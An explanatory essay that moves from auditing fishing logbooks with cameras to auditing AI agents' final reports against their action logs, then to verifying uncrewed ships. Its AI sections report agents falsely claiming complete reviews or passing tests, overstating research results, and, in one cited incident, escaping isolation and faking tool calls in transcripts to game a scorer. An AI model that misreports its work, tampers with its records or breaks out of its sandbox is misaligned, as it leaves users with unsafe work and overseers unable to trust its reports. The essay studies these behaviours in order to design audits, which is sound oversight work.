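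Cameras may have little effect without an audit. In a pilot in Palau, longliners with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as those without. Nobody compared the logbooks with randomly selected footage or sent the results back to the vessels. The trial was small and in a different fleet, so it is only weak evidence that the audit was what changed reporting in Australia.

A higher figure can still be inaccurate. *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, by Emery, Noriega and colleagues, later compared Australian logbooks with camera records and found that the two were similar for retained catch but less so for discards, with large differences between boats.

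### Reported seabirds on New Zealand's longliners

A New Zealand trial did have vessels without cameras for comparison. The black petrel, the seabird most at risk from the country's commercial fishing, feeds in waters where small longliners catch snapper. From October 2016, nine of these vessels volunteered to carry cameras. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, compared fishers' reports of seabird captures, across all species, from the seven years before the trial with those from its first two years.

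| Snapper longliners | Reported birds per million hooks, before | During trial |
|---|---|---|
| Camera vessels, no observer aboard | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Camera vessels, observer aboard | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Other vessels, no observer aboard | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Reports of birds doubled only on the camera vessels' unobserved trips, where crews had probably been leaving birds out. If birds had become more common, reports should have risen in all three rows. But the middle row is based on just 16 birds, so it is weak evidence.

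The organisers chose the camera vessels partly because those vessels fished where there were many black petrels, and their reported capture rates were higher than other vessels' even before the trial. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for vessel, season, year and location. With only the camera vessels in the model, reported captures were 1.6 times as high with a camera as without one (95 per cent range 0.9 to 2.9). With the whole snapper fleet, they were 2.2 times as high (1.4 to 3.8). The first range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model still gave a 95 per cent probability that reporting had increased.

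Five vessels fishing for another species, bluenose, reported no seabird captures on 3.1 million unobserved hooks before the trial. With cameras, they reported 26 on about 660,000 hooks. These captures were too sporadic to model reliably, but it's hard to believe the earlier count of zero was right.

Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham say the data don't show why reporting changed. Crews may have worried that a reviewer would find an unreported bird, or taking part in the trial may have made them more aware of seabird bycatch. The second explanation might not apply to a fleet that was required to carry cameras.

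### Did cameras increase the number of birds or just the names?

Better identification could also increase reports of one species without increasing the total. If a crew used to write "petrel" and now writes "black petrel", the black petrel count rises even though the crew reports the same number of birds. *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines* (Meyer and Hickcox, 2023) gives figures that help to test this. They cover small bottom longliners in the same waters over four fishing years, from October 2016 to September 2020. Combining the years gives these rates per million hooks.

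| Monitoring | Black petrels seen by observers or reviewers | Black petrels reported by fishers | All seabirds reported by fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer aboard | 9.4 | 7.9 | 105 |
| Camera, footage reviewed | 5.2 | 3.3 | 25 |
| Camera, footage not reviewed | not available | 2.0 | 11 |
| Neither | not available | 0.6 | 15 |

Fishers reported black petrels almost four times as often with a camera whose footage went unreviewed as with no monitoring. But they reported fewer seabirds overall, so better identification might explain much of the difference for black petrels. Meyer and Hickcox accept that misidentification could explain some of the shortfall on unmonitored vessels, but they think underreporting explains most of it.

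Unlike Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham's model, these rates don't adjust for differences between vessels or fishing grounds. Observers, for example, sailed more often with vessels that fished offshore, where black petrels are common. The trial is therefore better evidence about cameras, but the later figures are a good reason not to treat a doubling of reports as settled. They also show that crews with cameras still missed birds. Reviewers found 31 black petrels in the footage they checked, while fishers reported 20 on the same hauls.

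### Reported dolphins in New Zealand's national rollout

New Zealand began a compulsory rollout of cameras on fishing vessels in August 2023, and 127 vessels had them by 1 April 2024. Reported dolphin captures were seven times as high as in the period from 2018 until the rollout, according to RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). Reported albatross captures had more than tripled, and reported discards had risen by 46 per cent.

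These figures come from inshore vessels, mainly in the riskiest areas. The government first put cameras on vessels on the west coast of the North Island and in parts of the South Island where Hector's dolphins live. The deep-water company Sealord had none. If the earlier figures included vessels from safer areas, the switch to riskier areas would exaggerate the increase. Readers can't check this because RNZ gives neither the number of dolphins nor the amount of fishing.

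Seafood New Zealand, the industry body, told RNZ that the figures might reflect the season because they covered only part of a year, but that the main reason was probably that fishers were being more vigilant. By April 2025, a year later, reported dolphin captures were still 6.1 times as high, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*, which made the season a much less likely explanation.

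Reported deaths of Hector's dolphins make it even harder to attribute the change to nature. MacDuff, in *Fisher's fine for unreported dolphin death not enough*, says the industry reported one or no deaths in nets and trawls, apparently per year, between 2014 and 2022. In the first year of the camera rollout, fishers or observers reported 15. There are only about 15,000 of these dolphins, so the population can't have grown enough to explain the difference. Crews are also less likely to overlook a dolphin than to misidentify a petrel. Better reporting therefore probably explains most of the increase, although the exact multiple is uncertain.

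A large percentage increase can be misleading when the starting number is small. Reported kingfish discards rose by 950 per cent after the cameras arrived. Seafood New Zealand points out that an increase of that size can mean about one extra fish each time a vessel fishes.

### What 97 per cent agreement means

By 2025, fishers had reported 97 per cent of the protected-species captures that reviewers found, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026). The figure appears in a passage about surface longliners, which set hooks near the surface to catch tuna and swordfish. There were only 16 of these vessels in 2025. The figure may cover more of the fleet, because the wording refers to New Zealand's fisheries in general, but applying it to gillnetters or trawlers would be risky.

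The share of captures that fishers appear to report also depends on which footage reviewers watch. The ministry says it selects footage at random, with higher rates in riskier fisheries. Seafood New Zealand says reviewers also concentrate on trips involving protected species. Suppose reviewers find 50 captures in random footage, and fishers had reported 40 of them, or 80 per cent. If reviewers then watch 100 more captures because fishers had already reported them, the overall share rises to 140 out of 150, or 93 per cent. A separate figure for random footage would avoid this problem.

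Even a perfect match would show only that fishers reported what reviewers saw, and reviewers can miss animals. In an earlier New Zealand trial, researchers attached model seabirds made of flax to the lines, and reviewers found 89 per cent of them on the first viewing.

The surface longliners' history also shows why simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. All of these vessels had cameras by January 2024, but their reported seabird captures had already risen from 53 per million hooks in 2020 to 175 in 2023. The rate then reached 201 in 2024 and fell to 123 in 2025. The fall may be real, because stricter rules on protecting birds from hooks took effect in October 2024. Reported turtle captures rose from 12 to 46 between 2024 and 2025, even though the vessels had cameras in both years.

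In each year from 2018 to 2023, observers recorded two to five times as many birds per hook as fishers reported. If fishers really reported 97 per cent of captures after that, one might expect their figures to have jumped to the observers' level, but they didn't. Perhaps observers had sailed on trips that caught more birds than usual, or cameras miss some birds that a person on deck would see. The ministry says comparisons with earlier years are not straightforward.

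### A hidden dolphin and plans to record less

In February 2025, off the coast of Otago, a camera on the *Emma Jane* recorded someone cutting a net and a dead Hector's dolphin sinking. Only about 40 of the dolphins live in that area. MacDuff reports that the skipper answered "no" to the catch report's question about protected species. The skipper told officers that the animal was a seabird or a shark, and later that it was a common dolphin.

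The skipper was legally required to report the dolphin, although catching it by accident was not an offence. A court fined him $5,000 for failing to report it and $10,000 because another of his vessels had trawled in a closed area. He also forfeited both vessels, but got them back for $14,460.

Conservationists said that he could treat the penalties as a business expense, while Seafood New Zealand said the case showed that the system worked. Both have a point. The lie would probably have succeeded without the camera, but reviewers had watched only about 30 per cent of footage since 2023, and 18 per cent in the quarter to September 2025. At those rates, a $5,000 fine works out at an average of $900 to $1,500 per hidden capture, even if reviewers spot every capture in the footage they watch. That may be too little to deter a skipper whose honest report would count towards East Otago's limit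 of two dolphin deaths a year.

MacDuff says the government was seeking to roll back parts of the camera programme in 2026. A proposal under discussion in 2025 would let crews switch cameras off at anchor and on the way to and from port. This would give them more privacy, and little fishing happens at those times. But a crew could wait until the cameras were off to sort its catch or throw fish overboard. If the government adopts the proposal, it should require crews to finish sorting on camera before they switch the cameras off.

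### How British Columbia audits a logbook

British Columbia's groundfish fleet, which fishes with hooks and lines, has a more systematic way to decide whether to trust a logbook.

1. Cameras record all the fishing on every trip, and the skipper fills in the logbook for every haul.
2. After the trip, reviewers choose about a tenth of the hauls at random.
3. Reviewers count the fish in the footage, including those that the crew throws back.
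4. They compare their counts with the logbook, species by species, and score how well the two agree.
5. If the score is good enough, managers accept the logbook for the whole trip, including the hauls that nobody reviewed.
6. If it isn't, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the footage or for an observer on later trips.

Suppose a vessel makes 40 hauls and reviewers check four, allowing a difference of up to 10 per cent.

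| Fish in the four hauls | Logbook | Video | Logbook too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockfish kept | 40 | 42 | 5% |
| Rockfish discarded | 6 | 14 | 57% |

The logbook passes the check for kept fish but not for discards. A percentage limit needs an exception for small numbers, because a crew that records one fish where the video shows two is off by 50 per cent. Comparing each haul separately prevents over-reporting on one haul from hiding under-reporting on another.

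The extra cost gives skippers a reason to keep good records even when they don't expect a fine. It also falls mainly on those whose records are poor. Emery and colleagues recommended a comparable scoring standard for Australia, which had none when they published their study. They thought clear limits on acceptable error could improve reporting further, because fishers would know what the authority expected.

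An audit takes far less reviewing time than watching everything, and the regulator still gets a figure for every haul. But the figures for most hauls depend on the skipper's word. Passing the audit shows that the skipper's records were accurate for a random tenth of the hauls, which is good evidence about routine catches but not about a one-off event.

### The odds of finding a false entry

Suppose a vessel fishes 200 times in a season and reviewers check 20 of those events at random. If *k* of the logbook entries are false, the chance that reviewers check at least one of them is

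1 − C(200 − *k*, 20) / C(200, 20)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* events from *a*. For two false entries, this simplifies to

1 − (180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.19

| False entries among 200 | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |

A skipper who leaves out discards on every tenth haul will probably get caught, but if he hides two dolphins, reviewers have only about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That chance falls to 17 per cent if reviewers notice only 89 per cent of the animals in the footage, as in the test with model seabirds.

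An audit is therefore much better at detecting habitual misreporting than a single grave omission. If the skipper hides two dolphins every season, the chance of finding at least one rises to only about 65 per cent over five seasons. To reach 95 per cent within a single season, reviewers would have to check 155 of the 200 events, or 190 if the skipper hid only one dolphin.

### When to review more of the footage

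*How much is enough?*, a report on reviewing fisheries footage, bases the right amount of review on what the regulator wants to know. Reviewing a tenth of the footage may be enough to check a logbook but not to count a rare species.

Meyer and Hickcox tested this for black petrels by simulating a year of fishing with a known number of captures, about 74. They then used New Zealand's usual statistical model to estimate the total as if reviewers had watched only part of the footage.

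| Footage reviewed | Estimated captures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 18 |
| 10% | 89 | 17 |
| 50% | 80 | 11 |
| 90% | 75 | 5 |

With a tenth of the footage, the estimate was 20 per cent too high. The bias comes mainly from the model's use of 22 years of observer records, because observers had sailed more often where black petrels were common. Multiplying the captures in a random tenth of the footage by ten, without those records, would avoid the bias. But reviewers would see only about seven birds, so the estimate would typically be wrong by around 26 birds.

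Meyer and Hickcox suggest putting cameras on every bottom longliner and reviewing all the footage for several seasons, then using the results to decide how much to review afterwards. This would be expensive, though reviewing footage for large animals costs less than reviewing it for fish, because large animals are easier to spot when the video is played at high speed.

A regulator could therefore use two levels of review. Reviewers would search all the gillnet footage from dolphin habitat at high speed, looking only for large animals, and count fish in a random tenth of hauls. If 30 of the 200 events were in dolphin habitat, including both with hidden dolphins, the search would cover both, whereas the random sample alone would have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one. The regulator should keep the two sets of results separate, because only the random sample shows how accurate the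 logbook is overall.

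## Checking AI agents' own reports against their action logs

An AI operator can audit an agent's final reports much as British Columbia audits fishing logbooks, using the action log in place of video. Most of the research so far concerns coding agents, because they leave detailed logs. False reports are common in these studies, but the rate depends heavily on the task and on what counts as false.

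### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, a test built around a job where the truth is easy to establish. An agent has to review a set of files and explain how it scoped the review. There are five tasks:

- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service
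- reviewing a cloud infrastructure configuration
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release

Every tested model can take in all the files for a task at once, so an agent has no technical reason to skip any.

Under the study's definition, an agent overclaims when its final response reports an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Claiming to have read an unopened file is an overclaim even if the rest of the work is excellent. The researchers applied the definition leniently, counting a file as covered if a tool had shown the agent even one line that appears in no other file.

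Each of the 12 models ran 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (68 per cent), the agent missed at least one file entirely. For these incomplete runs, an AI judge compared the agent's final response and saved report with the list of missed files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 53 per cent of them, didn't mention the gap in another 28 per cent, and disclosed it in only 20 per cent.

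| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
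| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The ranking depends on whether failing to mention a gap counts against a model. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, but it didn't mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or made a false claim in every incomplete run.

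The false claims also hid defects. The researchers had planted one to four in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, while agents that had covered every file missed 32 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that somebody needed to look further.

### What raises the rate

The rate of overclaiming varied a lot between tasks but depended little on how much the agent had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more candid about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

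Many agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Agents covered every file more often when they had to delegate. But when a review was incomplete, Claude agents misled the user more often if they had delegated than if they had worked alone, and GPT agents misled the user nearly every time in both conditions. This doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest, because delegation also changes which reviews remain incomplete, and those may be the ones where a gap is hardest for the main agent to notice.

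The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models. They chose large sets of interconnected files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The 68 per cent figure therefore describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to a request to fix one bug. The agents may also have recognised that they were being tested, in which case they might report differently in real use.

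### What reports leave out in ordinary coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents, and compared the agent's plan, log and final report where the session had them. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

Most of this omission is harmless, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. But it limits what a user can learn from the report. An AI model that had to infer the agent's types of action from the report alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

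Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. Their index is

repair = overlap of report with plan − overlap of report with log

where overlap is the share of the report's steps that appear in the other record in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but never runs the test. If it reports all three steps, its report overlaps fully with the plan and two-thirds with the log, so the index is 0.33. Across 2,327 sessions, the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

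Part of that correlation comes from how the index is defined. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report can't overlap more with the plan than with the log, so the index can't be positive. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, but it still gives reviewers a reason to check planned steps that the agent never carried out.

Somebody read the logs for 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no action to support 63 of them. These were the difficult cases, so 63 out of 99 is not an estimate for all claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running a test. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed code change), but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work. An AI model judging the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported ones, so automating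 the comparison could miss many unsupported claims.

### How often developers object to a false report

Developers' complaints are a third source of evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Two people who checked a sample of 200 agreed that 93 per cent were genuine.

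Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58 per cent of the episodes, or about 3,640 of them. Typically, the agent said that a test, upload or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Even if each of these episodes had happened in a different session, no more than 18 per cent of sessions would have contained one. The shares for the different kinds of failure add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode could have more than one label.

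The 18 per cent is an upper limit only for misreports that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat. The study didn't count a false report if the developer believed it or fixed the problem without mentioning it, so the true share of sessions with a false report could be higher or lower.

Tang and colleagues found that self-reporting problems made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per developer message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The growth was not significant within code-editor or command-line sessions taken separately. False reports made up 27 per cent of episodes on the command line and 20 per cent in editors, so some of the growth may reflect the increasing share of command-line sessions.

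These results partly overlap with those of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because 5,785 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, the source of all their sessions. The two studies are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

### Research results and system cards

An agent can also describe its actions correctly but exaggerate what they achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The agents had not seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their write-ups overstated the results.

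Comparing an agent's report with its log would catch only some kinds of exaggeration. The log can show whether the agent ran an experiment and what score it got. But an agent might quote the score correctly and compare it with an unusually weak alternative, or leave out nine failed attempts and present the tenth as typical. The log would include the failed attempts, but a reviewer would need to know the field to see why they matter.

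Developers now check whether their own models make false reports. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". The card for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding work. A buyer can't safely compare the companies' figures unless both companies used the same tasks and the same definition of a false claim. The cards are also self-reports, since each company is reporting on its own products.

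### Error, omission and deception

These studies measure different things, including errors, omissions and deception. An error is a false statement made without intent to mislead. An omission leaves out something the user needed to know. Deception is a false or incomplete statement made to create a false belief.

| | Example | What the log can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tool wrongly returns "deployed", and the agent repeats it | What the tool returned, but an outside check has to show that it was wrong |
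| Omission | The agent skips four files and doesn't mention them | That it skipped them, but not whether it should have said so |
| Deception | The agent sees a test fail and reports success to win approval | That the failure was in its context, but not its purpose |

Comparing a report with a log can show that many statements are false and that the agent left things out, but it can't distinguish error from deception. The annotators in Tang and colleagues' study couldn't determine a cause for nearly half of the misreports. Snyder and Erbaugh had the same difficulty with Greenland's logbooks, where an unrecorded discard could be a lie or a busy skipper's mistake. To study deception, researchers would need other evidence, such as readings of the agent's internal activity or experiments that change what it stands to gain.

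For most purposes, an operator doesn't need to know whether an agent's false report was an error or deception, because a customer who ships untested software suffers the same harm either way. The remedy does depend on the cause, since clearer tool messages might fix an error but would do little about deception.

Operators also need to decide what a report must contain. Every report leaves out most of the log, so a reviewer can't call an omission misleading without such a rule. Fisheries regulators set one by prescribing the fields in a logbook. An operator could likewise require every report to list the files the agent didn't read, the tests that failed or never ran, and any action it can't undo.

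### What makes a log usable

A reviewer who finds no test run in the log can conclude that the agent ran no tests only if the log would have recorded one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that help reviewers judge whether it would have. Both apply to "policy-relevant" actions, those that matter for the rules in force, such as sending a file or querying a database.

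The first, the action coverage rate, shows whether the actions appear in the log at all:

action coverage rate = relevant actions with any entry in the log / all relevant actions

Despite the similar name, this isn't the coverage rate used in fisheries. The second measure, record fidelity, shows how much detail survives:

record fidelity = average, over the logged relevant actions, of (needed fields recorded / needed fields)

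Suppose an agent takes 50 relevant actions and the log has entries for 45 of them. The action coverage rate is then 90 per cent. A reviewer needs four fields to reconstruct each action: the tool, the input, the output and the time. If 30 entries have all four and 15 have only the tool and the time, record fidelity is (30 × 1 + 15 × 0.5) / 45, or 83 per cent. Although both rates are above 80 per cent, the reviewer can fully reconstruct only 30 of the 50 actions, or 60 per cent.

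Averages can also hide the fact that an important field is missing. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a company that requires a person to approve every payment can't check compliance from a log that never records approvals, no matter how many entries the log has.

The harder part of the first measure is its denominator, because the log can't supply the number of actions missing from it. An operator needs a second record. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a design with three:

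- A program that sits between the agent and its tools and copies each request and response.
- A hook that records each command before the computer runs it.
- A background process that notes when files appear, change or disappear.

After the session, another program compares these records with the agent's own structured account of its steps. An action missing from the account is "hidden", and one that appears only in the account is "fabricated". The program also compares inputs. In one example, an agent reports searching a system's Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn.

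Even three records have gaps. For instance, the command hook can show that the agent ran a Python script, but not what data the script sent over the internet. The design is still a useful starting point. Vispute and Kadam have tried the broader system on an agent that diagnoses faults, but they don't report how many false entries the comparison catches.

### Keeping the agent away from the log

A detailed log is little use if the agent can change it. Vispute and Kadam give the agent read-only access to the three records and share the files with the machine that hosts it, so they can be analyzed after the session. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels, and the last column below adds a weakness that remains at each level.

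| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | The system only adds entries, so nobody can delete or reorder them | Nothing reveals a change to the text of an entry |
| 2 | Each entry includes a code calculated from the one before it | Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later code |
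| 3 | A digital signature lets outsiders check the entries | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record |

At the second level, changing an old entry changes its code, so it no longer matches the code in the next entry. The operator could hide this by rebuilding the whole chain, but if an auditor kept a copy of the latest code every day, changes to entries made before a copy would still produce a mismatch.

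Protection of a log entry has to start when the system writes it because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing a log later can't show that nobody changed it before then. Signing entries immediately should add little delay. In their tests, a system that checked each tool call against the rules and signed the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. They built that system themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing.

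Agents have already tried to falsify such records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Agents that should have been isolated broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. They expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

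### Why stated reasoning doesn't settle a dispute

Many logs also contain the agent's reasoning, such as "I checked the remaining files and found nothing unusual". The log is good evidence that the agent wrote this sentence, but not that the sentence is true. Similarly, if a deck camera with a microphone recorded the skipper saying that the net came up clean, the regulator would have an authentic recording but still only the skipper's word about the net.

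Vispute and Kadam accept this limit in their system, where an agent records why it took each step and what it concluded. The agent may invent a sensible reason afterwards or write something plausible but empty. The actions can't reveal the true reason either. An agent might make the same tool call to check a database connection because it planned to test every component in order or because it noticed a particular error code.

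An agent's stated reasoning can still show a reviewer where to look, for example when the agent writes that it will skip the slow tests. The reviewer can also check whether the reasoning is consistent with the agent's actions, such as whether an agent that says it has ruled out a network fault ever tested the network. But the reviewer should mark a claim in the report as supported only if the agent's actions and their results support it, even when the stated reasoning agrees with the report.

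### Auditing 100 reports

Suppose an operator's agent finished 10,000 tasks in March. An audit could go as follows.

1. List every task, including those that the agent abandoned or somebody restarted, and lock the logs before choosing any.
2. Draw 100 tasks at random.
3. Split each final report into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time.
4. Compare each claim with the log and mark it supported, contradicted or unresolved.
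5. Count a report as an overclaim if the log contradicts at least one claim that the work was done or had succeeded.
6. Record serious omissions separately, using the operator's rule about what a report must contain.

One of the reports might read "I reviewed all 12 files, fixed the date bug and ran the tests, which pass."

| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed all 12 files | Text from 11 files | Contradicted |
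| Fixed the date bug | An edit to the date function | Unresolved until somebody tries the case that used to fail |
| Ran the tests | A test command and its output | Supported |
| The tests pass | 40 passes, followed by another edit | Unresolved for the final version |

In the last row, the tests passed, but the agent changed the code afterwards, so nobody knows whether the delivered version passes. A reviewer who only searched the log for a successful test would have missed this and accepted the claim.

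Suppose the audit finds overclaims in 8 of the 100 reports. With *p* for the share found, *n* for the number of reports and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the agent overclaimed in 8 of 100 sampled reports, it probably overclaimed in about 4 to 15 per cent of its reports on all 10,000 tasks, or between 400 and 1,500 reports.

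The range accounts only for sampling error. If another 12 reports contain unresolved claims and no contradicted ones, the number of reports in the sample that overclaim could be from 8 to 20. The operator should publish both figures, because an agent could otherwise improve its score by making vaguer claims or using tools that log less. Reviewers who miss contradictions would also make the rate look too low.

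The operator should calculate the error rate per report rather than per claim, because a user relies on the whole report, and one false claim about testing can be enough to make it unsafe to act on. If the 100 reports contain 400 claims and 10 of those claims are false, the error rate per claim is 2.5 per cent, which sounds much better than the 8 per cent error rate per report.

### What should follow a failure

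The operator should first tell the eight users and correct the work, then look for the same faults in the other 9,900 logs. If five of the eight reports listed tests as passing when no test had run since the last edit, a simple program could search for that pattern. The operator should keep those results separate from the random sample.

Some claims don't need to come from the agent. The scaffolding, which already records each tool call, could attach to every report a list of the files opened, tests run and messages sent. The agent would still have to explain its work, but the user would no longer depend on the agent for those facts.

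The operator should also decide in advance what result counts as a failure and what happens after one. In British Columbia, a fisher with a poor score may have to pay for a full review of the footage. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be having a person check every report of success until a new sample passes. Without a limit set in advance, a result of 8 per cent, with a range of 4 to 15, could pass as "consistent with" a 5 per cent target.

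A new sample may need to be larger than the first. If the operator changes the agent's instructions and finds 2 overclaims in 100 reports in April, the agent seems to have improved, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Finding 6 overclaims in 300 reports would be much stronger evidence of improvement, even though the rate is the same, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about one time in a hundred.

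Retraining an agent to pass an audit may teach it to satisfy the audit rather than report accurately. OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. There is no version without such training for comparison, so nobody can tell how much it helped, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Operators should test a retrained agent with checks they didn't use as rewards.

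### Omissions that no log shows

A log omits any actions and details that the system didn't record, and it also can't show what an agent noticed but chose not to mention. In OverclaimBench, agents that had seen all the lines needed to find a planted defect reported it 83 per cent of the time. In the other 17 per cent of cases, the log would look the same whether the agent had missed the defect or had recognised it and chosen not to report it.

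The researchers knew about those omissions only because they had planted the defects. An operator can do the same by adding known faults to copies of finished tasks and counting how many the agent reports. Researchers in New Zealand used a similar method when they attached model seabirds to fishing lines to test their video reviewers. The count would show how often reports omit important findings, but it still wouldn't explain why.

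## Verifying vessels that sail without a crew

Someone checking an AI agent's online work usually depends on logs from the operator's own systems. An uncrewed vessel's software produces similar logs, but radar that the operator doesn't control can also track the vessel across open water. Radar tracking matters because there is no crew to keep a logbook, and no observer or deckhand for an inspector to question afterwards.

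### Degrees of autonomy

Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* describes a range of autonomy, from ships with automated systems and a crew aboard, to ships that people control remotely, with or without a crew, to ships whose software makes the decisions.

Control of a ship can pass between crew, software and remote operators during a single voyage. A crew might take the ship out of harbour and leave by boat. Software might then steer it across open water until an operator ashore takes over near the destination. An inspector therefore needs to know who or what was in control at a particular moment, which a single label for the ship can't show.

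Few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated so far, though trials are increasing, according to the International Maritime Organization's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei of the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, sees attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

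The container ship *Yara Birkeland*, designed to sail autonomously, began commercial service in Norway in 2022 with a crew still aboard. Smaller boats have already operated without a crew. The US Navy has used them for surveillance in the Gulf, and in 2020 US scientists used wind-powered ones to survey pollock off Alaska when the pandemic stopped their usual surveys. The survey boats only counted fish, and commercial fishing without a crew would be harder because machines would have to handle the gear and sort the catch.

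### What the international code requires

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The code took effect on 1 July but isn't binding. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

The code's full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, including those that still have people aboard. It excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The relevant chapter of SOLAS does not cover fishing vessels, and IMO only invites governments to apply the code to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. The code therefore does not cover many of the small survey and patrol craft already at sea.

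Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever steers it. If there are people aboard, the master should be aboard too. Otherwise, the master may work from a remote operations centre. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one may hold it at a time. The master must also have the means to intervene. That may be difficult because a remote operator may supervise several vessels over slow or unreliable connections, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out.

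The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, certifies the ship and each remote centre that controls it. The company seeking approval writes the test plan, and the flag state approves it. The plan should cover faults, unexpected inputs and "fallback states", the safe conditions a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. Simulations can support the case for approval but should not replace full-scale trials.

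Because the company proposes the tests, it could leave out the situations its software handles worst. A flag state can reduce this risk by adding its own unannounced tests. The code also calls for annual surveys that include a review of operating records, and for another survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect a system's stability. Without the extra survey, the certificate could apply to a version of the software that the ship no longer uses.

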